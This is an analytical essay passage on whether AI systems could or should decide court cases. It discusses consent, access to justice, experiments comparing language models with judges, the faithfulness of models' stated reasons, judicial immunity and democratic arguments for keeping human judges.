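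English law comes closest to automated judgment in uncontested cases. When a defendant ignores a claim for a fixed sum, the claimant can usually obtain judgment without a judge considering the merits. In 2022 Parliament also authorised automatic online convictions for certain minor offences, which the government intended to use for offences such as fare-dodging and unlicensed fishing. A defendant who pleads guilty and chooses this route would receive a fixed penalty without a magistrate's involvement. A simple program can do this because the defendant has admitted the offence and the law has set the penalty.

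Newer court projects keep a person involved in decisions. According to Vos's speeches, China, Brazil and Argentina use AI extensively to inform judges, and the Chinese system for criminal sentencing still involves a human. A court in Frankfurt has tried a program called Frauke that suggests passages for judgments about delayed flights. A human must approve the awards made by the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator.

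England's own pilots have covered tasks such as summaries, transcripts and chronologies, according to Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. Birss issued the official policy, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, on 9 October 2026, three weeks before Vos retired. It allows AI to "support but not replace judicial decision-making" and requires a judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Vos thinks this checking will become too slow and expensive.

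### Small sums and poor litigants

In his second premise, Vos uses the amount in dispute to measure how much care a case deserves. But losing £500 hurts some people more than others. In a 2022 survey by the Money and Pensions Service, a government-sponsored body, a quarter of British adults had less than £100 in savings. If the car buyer is one of them, losing £500 could mean losing the car, and perhaps the job she drives to. A £50,000 dispute may matter less to a large company than that £500 does to her.

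This objection is strong against sorting cases by price alone but weaker against Vos's whole argument, because the woman with no savings is also least able to wait 50 weeks or pay a lawyer. She may have to choose between a machine and no help at all, like D'Amato's patients who could not afford a therapist.

Defendants may be less keen on cheaper decisions, which make it easier to bring claims against them. Companies that collect debts bring a great many claims. A firm with 10,000 unpaid bills of £60 each will not sue if each case costs £70, but it may sue over all of them if a machine court cuts the cost to £10. Many of those people do owe the money. But most people sued over debts in Los Angeles never respond, and if English debtors behaved the same way, the machine would usually have only the firm's account. It would then have to check claims against silent defendants at least as carefully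 as a good judge would, or its speed would mainly benefit creditors.

Nobody has good evidence yet about which group would gain more. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reported on a review that found the justice system measures AI's efficiency but not whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. A pilot could record how many people brought claims they would otherwise have dropped, and how many defendants lost cases they should have won.

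### Two tiers and reluctant consent

Another fear is that people with money will get human judges and everyone else will get a machine. Defenders of machine justice can answer that two tiers already exist, because not everyone can afford to go to court. Rose (2026) reported in *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* that the British justice minister Sarah Sackman used the same worry to argue for more AI in the courts. She said the country could not have the big London law firms at the cutting edge while courts were "stuck in the analogue age".

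Whether a machine tier would be inferior depends partly on who chooses it. Vos expects businesses to want machine decisions because they are quick and cheap. If companies that can easily afford a human arbitrator regularly choose the machine, it will be hard to call it a poor person's court, but that objection will look much stronger if only people without money use it. There is also a political risk that once a machine handles most small claims, a government short of money will have less reason to pay for the judges who hear the rest, and the wait for a human could grow from one year to three.

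That would undermine the consent on which Vos relies. In his example, an injured claimant can have a machine's figure today or a judge's in two years. If she is off work and behind with the rent, she will probably choose the machine whatever she thinks of it. Both she and the insurer have consented, but she had much less choice because the insurer could wait. Vos predicted in Edinburgh that agreement to machine decisions would "rapidly become automatic". That may be because people like them or because the alternative is so bad.

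Requiring both sides to agree also lets one side block a quick decision. A dealer who owes £500 gains from every month of delay, so he has good reason to refuse the machine and insist on a judge. The buyer then waits as long as before. Consent would therefore work best when both parties want a quick answer, but those parties are also the most likely to settle.

Parliament could instead send every small claim to a machine first and let the loser appeal to a judge. This removes the dealer's veto, but it imposes a machine's decision on him without his consent, which Vos says the courts should not do. It also saves much of the judges' time only if few people appeal. If 10 losers in every 100 cases appeal, judges hear 10 cases instead of 100. If 60 appeal, judges still hear 60 cases, and most of the parties have gone through two procedures. A high appeal fee would keep the number down by deterring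 the people with the least money.

A better safeguard for consent would be to guarantee a hearing before a human judge within, say, three months. Someone who still chose the machine would probably be choosing freely. But a state that could afford this guarantee would have much less need for machine judges.

Briggs (2026), a speech by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, treats this as a question for the people, particularly taxpayers, rather than for lawyers and judges. On that view, a democratic vote could replace each litigant's consent. But taxpayers would share the savings from machine justice every year, while the minority who went to court would bear its mistakes. Vos observes that most people take very little interest in courts until they have a legal problem. Many would therefore be voting on the price of a service they did not yet expect to need.

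## Does AI apply the law as well as a judge?

Vos's case for machine decisions depends on a forecast that AI will judge at least as reliably as people. Two American experiments tested a similar claim by giving a language model the same materials that federal judges had worked through. In both, the model followed the law more faithfully than the judges. Eric Posner, the University of Chicago law professor who ran the comparisons with Shivam Saran, still doubts that the model would make a better judge, because he thinks a judge should do more than follow the law.

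### The war-crimes appeal

The judges in the first comparison came from an older study, Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), which gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. The researchers wrote the briefs, which raised one fairly simple point of law. The four versions of the file varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's ruling was consistent with a precedent. The defendant's character had no legal bearing on the appeal, so a judge who only applied the law would have ignored it and responded to the precedent.

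The judges did roughly the reverse. Bownds (2017) reports in *Decision-making* that the precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions, while the defendant's characteristics had a large effect.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and compared its decisions with those of 31 judges. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the sympathetic portrait did not. Law students in the same experiment had behaved the same way. GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of its decisions and the students in about 85%, according to rough figures in Tech.co's *Study*. Posner and Saran also reworded the instructions in various ways to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, without success.

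The results favor GPT-4o less than they seem to. Spamann and Klöhn deliberately used a weak precedent, which a judge may have good reason not to follow. A model that follows such a precedent nine times out of ten may be giving it too much authority. The study also had only about eight judges for each version of the file, too few to detect a modest effect of precedent on their decisions.

The effect of sympathy on judges has more support. In another experiment, described on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, judges decided whether a man who had entered the United States had also committed forgery. His motive is irrelevant to the definition of forgery, but 44% ruled that he had committed it when he had come to earn money for his sick daughter, compared with 60% when he was hunting someone who had stolen from a drug cartel. The same researchers found similar effects in four other studies.

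### A car crash between two states

Posner and Saran's second comparison, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more routine problem with a clearer answer. When a road accident has connections with two American states, a court must first decide which state's law governs the claim. Under the older rule, it applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Under the newer standard, it weighs each state's connections to the dispute and applies the law of the one with the "most significant relationship" to it. If two Nebraskans collide in Kansas, the older rule leads to Kansas law, while the newer standard may well lead to Nebraska law because both drivers live there.

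The judges again came from an earlier study. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide such a case. They varied whether the court was in Wyoming, which uses the rule, or South Dakota, which uses the standard. They also varied how the accident was connected with Kansas and Nebraska, and which party was more sympathetic. The choice of law mattered to the parties because one state's law seemed to cap the damages.

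An answer counted as an error if it did not apply the law that the court's own approach required. By this definition, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no errors in any version of the case.

Klerman and Spamann had found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges. If it had no influence, their decisions might be no more accurate than tossing a coin. Suppose that each state's law is the correct answer in half the versions, and that 70% of judges choose the state without a cap whatever the file requires. They will be right 70% of the time in one half and 30% in the other, or 50% overall.

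The definition of "correct" is fairest to judges under the Wyoming rule. Posner and Saran acknowledge that under the South Dakota standard, a judge who weighs the connections differently may be using discretion the standard gives her. But the judges also made errors under the Wyoming rule, so discretion cannot explain all of their errors.

Sympathy does not explain the judges' decisions either, because which party was more likeable made no difference in this experiment. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary by Klerman and Spamann that Lutzi (2023) published for them, reports that judges leaned towards plaintiffs under both approaches, and that those who should have used the newer standard tended to decide by the older rule. Their earlier abstract adds that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Falling back on the older rule looks like habit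 or haste. Ignoring the cap could reflect a considered view that injured people should recover what they have lost, or a preference that the judges never examined.

The test put the judges at a disadvantage in other ways. They normally have clerks to research such questions and more than 50 minutes to think about them. The original study was public before OpenAI trained GPT-5, so the model may have learned something about the problem from it. The test also covered only one question about one accident, which is a small part of a judge's work. Still, many cases contain narrow questions that a careful reader can answer from the documents, and a model has an obvious advantage on those because it isn't affected by fatigue or by forgetting the rule.

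### Law or justice

A much larger comparison covered cases in which the legal rule and the fair result conflict. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) collected about 50,000 decisions in six experiments based on short written cases. The participants were laypeople, legal professionals including judges, and three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). A case of this kind might involve a tenant who would lose her home because she was in hospital and posted a form one day after a clear deadline.

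People balanced law and fairness, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in their decisions and reasons. When told to do justice, they ignored the rules. Asking for reasons or providing precedents changed little. The models became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for a litigant, or when asked to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they remained far more rigid than people.

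Asking for a prediction changed the models' answers, which suggests that they had learned something about how judges bend rules but did not use it when deciding for themselves. If so, their rigidity comes partly from how they interpret their instructions, and whoever writes those instructions has a good deal of power. Several hundred human judges would disagree about whether to forgive the tenant. If the country's courts used one of these models instead, an official who typed "follow the law" or "do justice" might settle the matter for every such tenant.

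The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a similar result for criminal sentencing. With suitable instructions, every model differed less from the judges' average sentence than the judges did. Nobody knows the right sentence, but the average of several judges' sentences is never further from it than those sentences are on average. For example, four judges might give a burglar two, four, six and eight years, an average of five. If the right sentence is three years, the judges are wrong by two and a half years on average, and a model that chooses five is wrong by two.

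A model whose decisions stay close to the average judge's should make smaller errors than a judge picked at random, at least when both have the same file. In a real courtroom, though, the judge may notice something about the defendant that the file leaves out. Such a model will also reproduce any prejudice that most judges share.

### Models from late 2026

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models on real criminal cases. The researchers collected 256 concluded cases from 18 countries and used 128 for the main evaluation. They changed the names, removed the outcomes, and gave the models the evidence, the statutes that might apply and comparable earlier cases. Each model had to choose the charge, the disposition and the sentence, and give reasons.

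Law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments for every case. The first recorded the court's decision, the second applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and the third argued from the story on unsupported legal grounds. Tu and colleagues then measured which of the three each model's outcome was closest to. The table gives their percentages as numbers of cases. Anyone can download the last three models listed.

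| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

To show which way a model errs, Tu and colleagues calculate

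polarity = (rigid misses − unsupported misses) ÷ all misses

The score runs from −1, when all of a model's misses are unsupported, to +1, when all are too rigid. GPT-5.6 had seven rigid misses and one unsupported miss, so it scores (7 − 1) ÷ 8 = 0.75. Of the four commercial models' 53 misses, 39 were too rigid, although Gemini 3.8 Flash's lean toward rigidity could be due to chance. The smaller downloadable models leaned toward unsupported misses.

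When the best models err, they still tend to err as GPT-4o did in the war-crimes appeal, but they seem to do so much less often. GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's own decision in 94% of cases, even though the lawyers had written a rigid alternative for each one. It chose exactly the right sentence in 85%. These figures make it hard to argue that a language model can only be a formalist. The newer models may be better, or the earlier cases in the file may have shown them how courts treat similar circumstances.

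The test cannot show that AI is better than a judge, because it counts whatever the court did as the right answer. No human judges took the test, so nobody knows how often a second judge would have agreed with the first. All the cases had publicly released recordings, and a model might recognise a well-known case from its facts even without the names.

### What "landscaping" means

Some judges have tried AI on a smaller task, working out what a word means. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a federal appeal court considered whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked AI and wrote a separate opinion about it. He found the answer helpful, although the point did not determine the outcome, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He reasoned that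 language models learn from a great deal of everyday writing, including advertisements and blog posts, so they might reflect how ordinary people use a word. Later that year he compared several models' answers on the phrase "physically restrained". Kieffaber calls the first opinion the legal equivalent of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that such methods have to bridge two gaps, the first of which is reliability. When they re-examined enthusiasts' published examples, they found that small changes to the model, its settings or the question could dramatically change the answer, often by enough to change who would win. They compare the method to a consumer survey in which the interviewer questions one person and makes up the questions on the spot.

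A model's answer can also be consistent without telling the court what it needs to know. If the question is how ordinary people use "landscaping", the answer helps only if it matches what they would say. In controlled experiments on similar questions, models' answers have correlated at best moderately with people's. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the hope that AI can make interpretation objective. A judge who consults a model still chooses which one to ask, how to word the question and when to stop asking.

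The parties in the gearbox claim could easily exploit this. The dealer's lawyer could ask 20 models whether a worn gearbox makes an eleven-year-old car "unsatisfactory", word the question in ten ways, and show the court only the answers that helped his client. A court could protect itself by fixing the questions in advance, putting them to several models and publishing all the answers. This would do much to close the first gap but little to close the second, which requires asking people.

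Researchers at Duke University have begun to address the second gap by comparing chatbots with people on what counts as "reasonable", a standard that courts use in cases ranging from contracts to accidents. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) reports that the chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends. "Satisfactory" is a similar standard, so the researchers' method would suit the car dispute well.

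### Whether a good advocate can sway the machine

A judge also has to be open to persuasion by the lawyers, because otherwise she isn't giving anyone a real hearing. But if she always agrees with the more skilful advocate, she favours whoever can pay for one. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested where models fall between these extremes. They chose 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Stronger and weaker AI advocates wrote arguments for both sides, and other models decided the cases after reading different pairings of these arguments.

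The facts stay the same, so a change in the result must come from the arguments or the order in which the model reads them, which Suttle and Lillis examined separately. If, hypothetically, one party won 70% of the time with the stronger advocate and 40% with the weaker one, the choice of advocate would change its win rate by 30 percentage points.

Researchers found that how easily a model appears to be persuaded depends on whether it hears one advocate or two opposing ones. Most earlier research used one persuader, and some of it found that larger models, and models that reason before they answer, are harder to persuade. Those findings may not apply in a courtroom, where opposing advocates argue.

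Nobody can say which of the models' decisions were wrong, since the appeal judges disagreed about the same cases. Advocacy sways human judges too, which is why litigants pay so much for good lawyers. But a lawyer cannot test her arguments on the judge who will hear her case. If a court used a publicly available model, she could try 50 drafts on it and file the one that won most often. To prevent this, the court might have to keep its model private, but then people would lose the advantage of being able to check in advance how it would rule.

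### Why stated reasons may not be the real ones

AI systems are good at explaining the law. In an experiment at Stanford, 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law, then compared answers without knowing which came from AI. They preferred the AI answers in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons (Toohey, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, 2026). The answers were short, like those a tutor gives a student (University of Copenhagen, *Law Professors prefer AI*, 2026), so the experiment did not test whether the AI could decide a case.

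In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, on the official Polish exam that qualifies people to decide appeals over public contracts. All three did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions but failed the written part, in which human candidates have two hours to analyse a case and draft a judgment. The researchers attributed the failures to invented material, wrong citations and weak argument. Newer models would probably do better, but the models tested were much better at answering questions about the law than at writing a sound judgment.

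In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to predict whether the Court had found a violation and explain why. Three senior law students rated the explanations against the Court's own reasoning. The Court had found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases the students assessed, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been right 77% of the time.

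With minimal instructions, GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the Court's decision in 82% of the 22 cases, one case more than that program. When an expert spelled out the Court's method step by step, the students' rating for thoroughness rose from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but the model predicted one fewer case correctly. Twenty-two cases are too few to show which instructions produce better predictions, and a model that disagrees with the Court is not necessarily wrong. The result is still a problem for Volokh's competition, because a panel that read only the opinions might well have preferred the more thorough set.

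A language model's reasons can differ in quality from its results because of how it produces text. It writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. If it names the winner first, everything after that explains a choice it has already made. Making it reason first helps, because the reasons can then influence the result. Even then, factors that its written reasons never mention, such as one party's poor spelling, may affect the calculations behind each word.

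Recent models also work through a problem in a hidden stage before they answer. In the human rights test, GPT-5.4 used an average of about 1,700 to 3,550 tokens (small chunks of text) in this stage, more than in the answer itself. OpenAI does not release the hidden text. It sometimes provides a summary, but under the minimal instructions the summary was empty in half the cases. Someone who lost such a case would see less than half of the text the model produced in deciding it.

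Grimmelman and colleagues argue that this undermines people's reason for accepting judicial opinions, which is that an opinion normally shows how a judge worked from the legal materials to the result. A machine can produce a convincing opinion without doing that work, so a convincing opinion no longer proves that anyone did it. Posner likewise said in an April 2026 lecture that it was unclear whether an AI's stated reasons motivated its decisions.

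Human judges have the same problem, and Posner calls the gap between how they justify decisions and how they really make them the "paradox of the official story". A judge who goes easier on a forger because of his sick daughter is unlikely to say so in her opinion. A model has the advantage that researchers can run the gearbox case through it a thousand times, change only the buyer's name or spelling, and see whether she wins less often. They can't do that with a sitting judge, who would remember the first hearing. A court could therefore have good grounds for trusting a model's decisions without trusting the reasons it gives. But if the buyer lost, the test results wouldn't tell her what was wrong with her claim.

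### Is sympathy a mistake?

*Judge AI* sides with the human judges. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Kansas City, quotes its main point, that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". On this view, a judge should be able to depart from a rule when following it would produce a result that is bad on moral, social or policy grounds. Posner and Saran add that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the law students did. They argue that it must therefore be a worse judge than the professionals, unless the students are better ones. In his lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks AI is formalist because it learned from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions and leave out much of what influenced the judges.

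A model's agreement with students is weak evidence that it is unfit to judge. Students are unfit for many reasons, such as never having run a trial, and a model that agrees with them on one point of law need not share their other failings. A student and an experienced accountant should get the same total from a column of figures. The argument would work if experience taught judges when to relax a rule, but the experienced judges in the car-crash study often applied the wrong rule with no sign that they were aiming for a better result.

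A stronger reply is that the war-crimes experiment is poor evidence that judges depart from rules wisely. A judge who disregards the car dealer's mumbled warning is following the rule's purpose, and she would do so whether or not she liked the buyer. In the war-crimes appeal, the legal question was the same for both defendants and only their portraits differed. Any moral or policy reason to let the sympathetic man win applied equally to the unsympathetic one, yet the judges treated the two men differently.

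Posner could answer that sympathy often makes a judge notice that a rule is working badly. She feels sorry for the buyer, looks at the rule again, and realises that a warning nobody could hear is useless. This is plausible, and it resembles what the British judges said about practical reasoning. But it justifies sympathy only as a prompt to look for a legal reason. If she rules for the buyer without a reason that she would also apply to a rude buyer, she is doing a favour for someone she likes. The law sometimes makes a person's circumstances relevant. A judge might rightly shorten the forger's sentence because his daughter is sick, but her illness has no bearing on whether he committed forgery.

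Sympathy was irrelevant to the point of law, so the judges were wrong to let it sway them and GPT-4o was right to ignore it. Posner is right about rules that misfire, and a judge who could never depart from the literal wording would be a bad one. But we can no longer safely assume that a machine would be that rigid. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found signs of conceptual competence in how models judge whether someone has broken a rule, and argued that memorisation alone could not easily explain them. The late-2026 results on criminal cases also suggest that the best models can usually take circumstances into account, at least when they have comparable cases to work from.

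Posner also argues that a human should decide the closest cases. He told his lecture audience that he wanted "a human to flip the coin" because people could then argue about the result, according to the University of Chicago Law School. A coin toss is no more accurate when a human does it, so this argument would apply even to a machine that never made a legal mistake.

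## Do accountability and fair treatment require a human judge?

If Posner is right that a human should decide even the cases that come down to a coin toss, judges contribute something besides accuracy. Suppose an AI system is as accurate as the judges it would replace, and its mistakes do not fall mainly on any one group. The British judges' points about practical reasoning and lying witnesses then matter much less, because they mostly concern getting the right answer. Philosophers and lawyers have four main arguments for keeping human judges even then.

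### Someone must answer for the use of force

If the car dealer loses and refuses to pay the £500, the court can send enforcement agents to take his goods and sell them. That power is the starting point for an argument about accountability:

1. The state may use force against a person only if someone is answerable for the decision to use it.
2. Only a person who made the decision can answer for it, by explaining it and facing the consequences if she made it badly.
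3. A machine has no career, money or liberty to lose.
4. So a person must make every decision that the state will enforce.

The second premise is doubtful. A hospital is accountable for a faulty scanner even though nobody there decided to misread the scan. A state could likewise appoint an official to choose the court's AI system, test it and publish its errors. It could also promise compensation to anyone the system wronged, which the dealer might prefer to a judge's apology.

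Defenders of the argument can reply that such an official answers only for the system as a whole. She can tell the dealer that the system gets 4% of claims wrong, but no person considered his side before the state took his money. That loss has more to do with being heard and getting reasons than with accountability. On accountability alone the objection succeeds, because the person who must answer for a machine court need not have judged each case.

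In *AI and Civil Justice*, UK Supreme Court justice Briggs (2026) raises a more practical worry about who would be accountable for the AI. Judges swear an oath to do justice without fear or favour, whereas a few mostly American companies own the AI platforms and owe the United Kingdom no loyalty. This is a good reason for a court to control its own system, but it is not an objection to a system that a court had built and tested itself.

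Briggs also says that Brazilian judges who use a language model they subscribe to privately are personally and entirely responsible for the resulting decisions, but have no equivalent liability when they use tools the courts have approved. Brazil still has human judges, but it seems to have moved some of the responsibility to the institution that chose the tool.

### The Nevada judge

The argument also assumes that human judges face consequences for their decisions, but an American case from August 2026 shows that those consequences can be limited.

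T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer, represented himself in his divorce in a Nevada family court. Yona reports in *No Can Sue* that Judge Mari Parlade considered five of his motions together and denied them as frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules require. Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He concluded that AI had missed it and that the judge had never looked. The mistake is weak evidence that AI was used, since a hurried clerk could also make it and a language model can usually read lower-case letters.

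Phillips sued the judge in federal court. American judges have absolute immunity from damages claims over their judicial acts, so he argued that her decision was not a judicial act. He said she had relied "wholly" on AI and had therefore delegated the entire decision.

Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case on 12 August. Eugene Volokh quotes her reasoning at length in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026). Immunity covers judges who make errors, act maliciously or exceed their authority. It fails only if the act was not judicial or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. To decide whether an act was judicial, a court considers four things:

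- whether it is a normal function of a judge
- whether it happened in the judge's chambers
- whether the dispute centred on a case before that judge
- whether it arose from dealings with the judge in her official capacity

None of these depends on how the judge reached her decision. Navarro wrote that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" and that Phillips had cited no authority showing that the judge lacked jurisdiction.

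The ruling does not establish that Parlade used AI. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*, points out that no fact in the decision supports the allegation. Navarro did not need to investigate it, because the lawsuit would have failed even if the allegation were true. She held that suing a judge in federal court is the wrong way to complain that the judge left decisions to AI, not that judges may do so. Other courts need not follow her decision, because it comes from a single trial court.

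Immunity is useful because judges who had to defend a lawsuit from every angry loser might start favouring the parties most likely to sue. But it has limits. Reason's *Michigan judge can be sued for livestreaming a mock hearing* (2026) reports that a federal appeal court refused immunity to Kenneth King, who had staged a hearing for a 15-year-old who fell asleep on a school trip. The two rulings are odd together, because a judge may have to pay damages for holding a pretend hearing but not for making a real ruling without thinking about it.

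Volokh notes that a litigant in Phillips's position can also raise the complaint on appeal, or ask a higher court to order the judge to do her duty. Appeals can work well against bad uses of AI. According to ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, an appeal court in Georgia overturned a divorce decree because the trial judge's order relied on fake case law. But appeal courts mostly review the ruling itself, so if a machine wrote a sound order and the judge signed it unread, the court would probably uphold it.

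A litigant can also complain to the body that disciplines state judges, and immunity from lawsuits does not prevent discipline. *Embattled ex-judge beats lawsuit by woman jailed over ‘daddy issues’* (Manins, 2026) describes another Georgia case, in which a young woman could not sue Shermela Williams, the judge who had briefly jailed her. Williams still had to testify at a misconduct hearing in 2025, and she is no longer a judge. In the most serious cases, a legislature can remove a judge by impeachment. *Three judges, three scandals and new scrutiny of judicial accountability* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a lawmaker filed articles of impeachment against an Atlanta judge in June 2026.

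| Remedy | What it does for the loser | If a machine had decided |
|---|---|---|
| Suing the judge | Usually nothing, because she is immune | The state could agree to pay for errors |
| Appeal | Can correct the result | Can correct the result |
| Discipline | Nothing directly, though the judge may suffer | Could reach only the people who run the system |
| Removal | Nothing directly, but protects later litigants | The court could withdraw the system |

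Discipline and removal are the only remedies here that need a human judge, and they work only if someone finds out what the judge did. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that Judge Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, blamed a flawed order on a draft that a law clerk had prepared with AI, which went out before anyone had checked it. That order had visible mistakes, but a competent one prepared the same way might never have raised suspicion. A Texas federal judge told a newspaper that he had used AI in an election-law case, but even the appeal judges reviewing one of his election cases were unsure whether it was the same case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

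Human judges are accountable, but less than the argument for requiring them assumes, and hardly ever to the people they wrong. An AI court could do more for those people if it kept good records of its errors, gave them a right of appeal and had a compensation fund. Without any of these safeguards, an AI court would leave them worse off than a human judge would.

### A judge who could stand where the litigant stands

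Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, do not rely on human judges being more accurate or easier to punish. They argue from democratic equality, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. In a democracy, people rule themselves as equals.
2. When one person judges another, they remain equals only if their roles could be reversed, so that the judge could one day face a judgment of the same kind.
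3. A machine can never be a defendant.
4. So a machine's judgment is not a form of self-rule, however good it is.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Twelve jurors decide whether to convict a man of theft, and any of them could be on trial next year under the same law. This gives them a reason to think "there but for the grace of God go I". The argument requires only that jurors could be defendants themselves, not that they feel sympathy. A cold, impatient juror would therefore qualify, while a chatbot would not, even if it expressed the warmest concern.

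Many judges are unlikely ever to be in the litigants' position. A High Court judge on a good salary will probably never face eviction, let alone claim asylum. The usual reply is that the law applies to her anyway. If she rules that a seller's mumbled warning counts, that rule will apply to her the next time she buys a used car. But reversibility, the possibility that judge and litigant could trade places, is quite a weak protection for asylum seekers, because the judge would have to lose her own country to be in their position.

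Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes the more fundamental objection that role-reversibility matters because it serves other ends, which a society with AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, one purpose might be to stop judges from imposing burdens that they and their friends will never bear. Human judges need this check because they have interests to protect. An AI judge may not need it, since it has no such interests or friends, and the people who write its rules would still have to live under them.

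Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that equality matters whether or not it produces good judgments. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) call their reason "deontic", meaning that it concerns what people owe each other regardless of the results. They would therefore keep humans in "certain spheres" even if machines were better in every practical respect. This will not persuade someone who sees equality only as a means to fair results.

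The argument is most convincing for criminal trials, in which a community blames one of its members and may imprison them. It seems disproportionate for a £500 dispute about a gearbox. Neither the buyer nor the dealer needs to be condemned by an equal, and both would probably be satisfied with a quick, correct decision.

### Reasons that somebody holds

Courts give reasons for their judgments, and a language model can write reasons too. Some critics think the loser is still missing something:

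1. When the state takes something from a person, it owes him its reasons.
2. To give someone your reasons, you must believe them, have acted on them and be ready to defend them.
3. Nobody stands in that relation to the reasons a machine produces.
4. So a person who loses before a machine receives a document but not the reasons that the state owes him.

This would be true even if the written reasons accurately described how the machine reached its answer, which is doubtful at present. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a system that raises the problem, which Nevada officials planned to use in disputes over unemployment benefits. The AI tool would read the hearing transcript and the documents, then provide its own analysis and recommend whether to approve or deny the claim. A human referee who agreed would sign and issue the decision. Officials aimed to cut the time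 for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

The referee could make the machine's reasons her own, just as a minister can sincerely deliver a speech that someone else wrote. One way to check is to ask her a question the document does not answer, such as why a doctor's letter made no difference to the claimant's case. She can answer if she has thought about the case, but if she merely found the draft plausible, she will have to read the letter first.

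In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, disputes the first premise. He points out that the state often acts without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court can decline to hear a case without explaining why, and a trial judge may reject an objection with a single word. Juries are an even better example, because they usually send people to prison without giving reasons. Huq adds that for a defendant with no legal training, the criminal courts may already be as baffling as an algorithm.

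These examples show that courts do not always meet the supposed duty, but the duty may still exist. A person who goes to prison might reasonably wish that the jury had explained its verdict. The second premise is harder to defend. When five appeal judges agree on a result for slightly different reasons, one may write an opinion that the other four can tolerate. Nobody may hold exactly the reasons in that opinion, yet few people would say that the loser was given no reasons.

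Huq quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who described giving reasons as "a way of opening a conversation". A machine might do this better than a judge, because a judge does not normally discuss the case with the parties after giving judgment, whereas an AI system could keep answering the dealer's questions. But it could not offer him a person who has looked at his case and is willing to tell him to his face that he should pay. How much that matters probably depends on what the party has lost. A parent who has lost custody of a child has a strong claim to such a person, while the dealer's claim is fairly weak.

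### Mercy and changes in the law

The last of the four arguments is about what happens to the law when machines apply it for a long time. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman develop it in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019). They contrast "equitable justice", which fits a decision to the particular case and allows the judge to question the principles she applies, with "codified justice", which values standard procedures and consistent results. They fear that AI will push courts towards the second kind and that people will gradually come to prefer it, because a machine does it so well. The argument can be put like this:

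1. Any general rule will sometimes be unjust, and old rules become unjust more often as society changes.
2. To keep the law just, the people applying it must be able to relent in a hard case and to rethink the rule.
3. AI judges would do less of both, and the public would slowly stop expecting either.
4. So humans should go on judging, at least where mercy or a change in the law may be needed.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that a machine could not show mercy, even in principle. They think mercy depends on role-reversibility. A judge who shows mercy recognises that she could have been the person in front of her, which a machine could not truthfully do.

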